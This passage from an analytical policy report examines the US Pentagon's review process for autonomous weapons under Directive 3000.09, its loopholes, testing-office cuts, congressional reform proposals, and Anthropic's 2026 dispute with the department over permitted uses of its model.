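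The Pentagon became less forthcoming after it rewrote the directive in January 2023. That year DefenseScoop repeatedly asked whether the department had approved any autonomous weapons. Officials declined to discuss particular weapons or explain why. Horowitz would say only that "lots of conversations" were going on about different systems. In August a senior Pentagon specialist in autonomy said that the department had started the process and was putting the new rules into practice, but that the details were classified.

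The specialist's remark suggests that at least one weapon had entered the review by the summer of 2023. It is weak evidence, though, because "started" could also mean that the new working group had begun to meet.

The official refusals to answer are even weaker evidence. If officials give the same reply whether they have approved ten weapons or none, the reply doesn't reveal the number. The Pentagon answered the question in 2019, when the number was zero, and declined to answer it in 2023, which may slightly suggest that the number had risen. But a decision to keep all reviews secret would explain the change equally well. The department has a plausible reason for secrecy, since an enemy who knew which weapons could choose their own targets would know where to put decoys.

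Silence also doesn't show that weapons are escaping the review. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many weapons the services submitted, how many the officials rejected or sent back, and how many the services documented as exempt. A count of approvals alone would not help much, because ten approvals from ten submissions might mean either that the officials approve everything or that the services fix problems before they submit a weapon.

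### Replicator and the reports to Congress

In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks, who had signed the revised directive, launched the Replicator programme. Within two years, it was meant to field thousands of drones cheap enough to lose in combat. Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons.

In 2024, the Pentagon chose the Switchblade 600 as one of the first weapons for its Replicator programme. An operator normally selects the munition's target, so it could count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. Replicator is therefore poor evidence either that the Pentagon was reviewing autonomous weapons in large numbers or that thousands of them bypassed the review.

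Congress has since required the secretary to send the defence committees a "comprehensive report" each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes this requirement, which is part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. It also describes the approval process, but doesn't name any weapon that has completed it. The following year's act extended the reporting requirement to legal reviews, according to AGORA's summary. Committee members may therefore know much more than the public does.

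### Weapons that stay outside the review

A military service can avoid senior review without breaking any rule by classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous. It can do this even if the weapon is able to find and attack targets on its own, as long as the weapon's only documented mode waits for an operator.

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile is an early example of how hard such a label is to check. The missile can search for an enemy ship by itself in the last part of its flight. *The New York Times* reported in November 2014 that the Pentagon considered it only semi-autonomous, and that DARPA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, would not explain how the missile selected targets because the information was classified. The label is correct if the crew selects one ship and the missile finds that ship again, but not if the missile attacks whichever ship in the area best matches a profile, and outsiders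 cannot tell which it does.

The label also affects the evidence that testers collect. Suppose a drone proposes targets, one proposal in 100 is wrong, and its operators reject nine out of ten of the wrong ones. About one attack in 1,000 will hit something it should not. If a commander under jamming lets the drone attack without waiting for approval, the rate rises to one in 100, even though the recognition model is unchanged. The directive requires specific approval before such a change of use. But the change may be a single setting, and a service that has tested the drone only with an operator approving each attack may have no data on how the drone performs without one.

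One remedy would be to classify weapons by what they can do, as the UN experts' description does, so that the drone with the hidden ability would need review. This might also require review of many weapons that people always direct, and three senior officials can examine only a limited number. A narrower remedy would be to require senior review only when switching from one mode to the other needs no new hardware and little new code.

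The exemption for defensive weapons is easier to see and may soon cover many more systems. The compromise defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones. A network of guns that picks out and shoots down drones around an air base would probably be exempt if an operator could halt it in time. Yet the Patriot and Aegis accidents involved defensive systems of this general kind. A base near a town may also have far more harmless aircraft around it, including police drones and air ambulances, than hostile ones.

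The waiver for urgent military need is now the most visible way around the review, because the secretary has to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days. Labeling a weapon semi-autonomous requires no such notice, so an official who wanted to avoid attention would have good reason to stretch that label rather than seek a waiver. A low number of waivers therefore would not show that few weapons had bypassed the review.

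Targeting software can avoid the review because it is not itself a weapon. If a program recommends a target and a person approves it, the drone that carries out the attack is semi-autonomous. The services can therefore field the program and the drone separately, and no senior official has to consider how often the two will hit the wrong target when used together.

A House draft of the defence bill addressed part of this gap. It would have required the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The draft covered target development, the choice of munitions and recommendations to attack. Guidelines are a weaker check than senior approval, but they would apply to software that might never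 undergo a weapon review.

The directive also applies only to the Department of Defense, so the CIA, which has flown armed drones for years, would not need the three officials' approval for its own autonomous weapon.

### Is the review worth having?

Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon policy office that dealt with the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop that the new working group was meant to be "essentially a clearing house" for people unsure whether their system needed review. If it works that way, much of the benefit comes before the three officials see anything. A design team that learns early what reviewers will ask can narrow the search area, improve the controls or plan better tests. The directive could then have influenced many designs even though there were no formal reviews before 2019.

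Horowitz has also argued that the directive helps the military build useful weapons. Officials who wrongly believe it bans autonomous weapons may abandon a design that reviewers would have approved. The clearer definition of "specific target group", which Scharre welcomed, leaves the services less room to classify a weapon in whatever way suits them.

Critics doubt that an internal review can restrain the institution that runs it. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic want binding international law, which a defence secretary could not rewrite. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association wrote in 2023 that the revised directive seemed designed to make it easier to add autonomous weapons to the arsenal.

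The Pentagon would probably not deny Klare's charge. Its spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the policy exists so that the department can field autonomous weapons "safely, responsibly, and in accordance with the law" if it needs to. The dispute is over whether the process would stop a bad weapon that the military strongly wanted. Neither side bases its case on a documented example of reviewers rejecting a weapon, or approving one that later went wrong.

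The critics' argument about permanence is the harder one to answer, because the department can stop asking the directive's questions about testing, controls and bystanders, good as they are, and the President has already ordered the department to update the text. Supporters can reply that a treaty would take years and that most of the directive's requirements apply even to weapons that skip the senior review. These are good reasons to keep the directive, but they do not make it harder to weaken.

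### Less testing and more drones

The people who check weapons are losing resources while the Pentagon tries to field drones faster. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, a total of 46. The Arms Control Association reports that this year's budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

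If Congress agreed and the number of programmes stayed the same, the office would have a third as much money per programme, or a sixth if the number doubled. The number of trials would not fall by the same proportion, because the services' own test agencies run most operational tests. The office approves the test plans of the programmes it oversees and reports on the results independently of the services, so the cut mainly threatens the outside check on whether a service's tests were realistic, which is what reviewers most need to know about a target-recognition model.

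The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could give the people who use the weapons control over more of the testing. Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026, with a four-star headquarters and "service-like authorities" to speed the adoption of drones and robots. Vincent reported that a memorandum of 30 November calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January and for an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new unified command, but the memorandum says that if it does not, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

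The Senate committee had already proposed a similar command in June. According to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026), a staff member said the bill would give the command "some test and evaluation authorities, and limited acquisition authorities". A single headquarters could compare faults across drones that different services bought and train operators to a common standard. But a commander responsible for fielding large numbers of drones quickly has an obvious interest in favourable test results. The more testing the command does itself, the more reviewers will need the independent office that is facing the cut to examine that testing.

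Senator Gallego (2026) raised another risk of haste in his 12 June letter to Hegseth, arguing that a drone that killed allied troops or civilians in a host country could lead that country to restrict American bases or overflights. An adversary might therefore try to trigger such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Reviewers should consider the possible loss of access when they assess the severity of an error, because the military's safety standard would put a strike that killed one person in its top severity category whether or not the United States also lost an air base.

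Gallego set out six questions and asked for answers by 26 June:

- How will the updated directive prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, or through AI targeting recommendations?
- Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use such incidents to undermine American access to allied territory?
- How is it balancing rapid adoption against manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm?
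- What safeguards protect civilians in host countries?
- Has the department told allies about autonomous weapons in their territory or passing through it, and how often does it brief them?
- Who is working on civilian harm, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon drone organisation, have dedicated staff for it?

The first question is well chosen because it treats targeting software and weapons as a single problem. However, the letter overstates what the existing rules require in one respect. Gallego wrote that the directive's procedures ensure that weapons "allow for termination", but the 2023 text requires this only of supervised weapons.

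### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company supplying the Pentagon, tried to set its own limit on autonomous weapons. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic said its model, Claude, was in use for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

The dispute grew out of questions Anthropic reportedly asked about how the department was using Claude. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials became concerned that the company might object to some uses and try to limit them. The Pentagon reportedly asked Anthropic and other AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". This was in line with a 9 January order in which Hegseth called for vendors to accept any lawful use of their models, according to the Arms Control Association.

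Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms but refused to permit use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

In response, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, bar defence contractors from working with it, and move away from its products within six months. Anthropic went to court on 9 March. A district court in California granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but an appeals court denied its request for a stay on 8 April. Later that month, the Congressional Research Service interpreted the second ruling as undoing the first.

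The dispute did not concern a known weapon, since as of April the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The recognition models in earlier sections are usually much smaller and do only one job. A general-purpose model would more likely appear in the software that assigns targets to drones, where the directive's coverage is least clear.

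The Pentagon's phrase "all lawful purposes" could also cover a weapon that failed the senior review, because failing would not by itself make the weapon unlawful. Directive 3000.09 requires the review, but the directive is department policy, and no statute required the review when the dispute began. A supplier that accepts all lawful uses is therefore relying on the Pentagon to keep its policy and apply it strictly.

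The department has a reasonable argument for keeping the decision in government hands. A developer cannot see classified test results or the other safeguards in a weapon, and it does not answer to voters. Its refusal may also achieve little if a competitor agrees to supply a similar model. But the developer usually knows best how it trained the model and where the model fails. Its warning that the model is unreliable is evidence that a serious review would examine, and punishing the developer may discourage other suppliers from giving such warnings.

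### What Congress may change

The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft would write the review into law, set standards for human judgment and prohibit some uses, according to the committee's summary. The relevant sections of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) were 1647, on autonomous weapons policy, and 1653, on human oversight of the use of force. Most of the language came from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft.

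The Arms Control Association's account of the draft allows a comparison with the existing directive.

| Subject | Directive of January 2023 | Senate committee's draft of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the review | Policy that the department can rewrite | Law that only Congress can change |
| Stopping an attack | Operators must be able to stop supervised weapons; others must keep within limits, break off or ask for input | Systems must allow supervision, have methods for intervention or termination, and have a fail-safe that enables manual control |
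| Records | A general principle that AI methods and data should be traceable | Systems must keep records of target-selection data and logic |
| Testing | Realistic tests that include enemy action | The operational test director must ensure that systems work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" |
| Incidents | No central repository | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

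The rule on stopping an attack could make the most difference, but its effect depends on its wording. An operator cannot supervise a munition that searches for tanks for an hour without radio contact. The rule would prohibit this munition if supervision has to continue until impact, but the munition could comply with little change if a timer, a fixed search area and an automatic self-destruct count as supervision and methods of termination.

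The repository may be the most useful proposal for reviewers, mainly because it includes near misses. Suppose a drone makes an unintended engagement once in 1,000 launches, while operators have to call off a wrong attack once in 50. After 300 launches, there is only about a 26% chance that the drone has made an unintended engagement, but the repository should contain about six near misses. Reviewers could look for a common cause before anyone died. This works only if units report honestly and the repository also includes incidents from tests, such as those that revealed Patriot's fault before the 2003 war.

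The draft would give the operational test director more to do, while the budget request would leave the office with a third of its money. The directive gives the director no power to block a weapon, and the account of the draft mentions none.

The Senate draft would also have banned using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting.

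The House version also called for a revised directive but left more of the substance to the department. ARI, an advocacy group, complained in its statement *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons* that the House had failed to strengthen the requirements for human oversight and control. The two chambers agreed on some need for incident reporting. A House Armed Services subcommittee text included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, alongside a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

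The section headings on research and testing in the compromise bill show that two relevant Senate proposals survived in some form. One improves an "alternative test and evaluation pathway" for designated programmes, and the other covers the development and testing of low-cost weapons. The U.S. House of Representatives bill also has a section on deputy directors for the operational test office and the availability of its annual reports, which suggests that Congress expects the office to keep reporting. Another section creates or governs a "test and evaluation repository", but this belongs to the centre that manages the Pentagon's test resources and is different from the Senate's repository of incidents.

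These headings do not show what happened to the Senate's main provisions on autonomous weapons, which were in a separate part of its bill with the sections on cyber operations and AI. The codified review, the means of termination and the incident repository should therefore count as proposals unless they appear in the enacted law.
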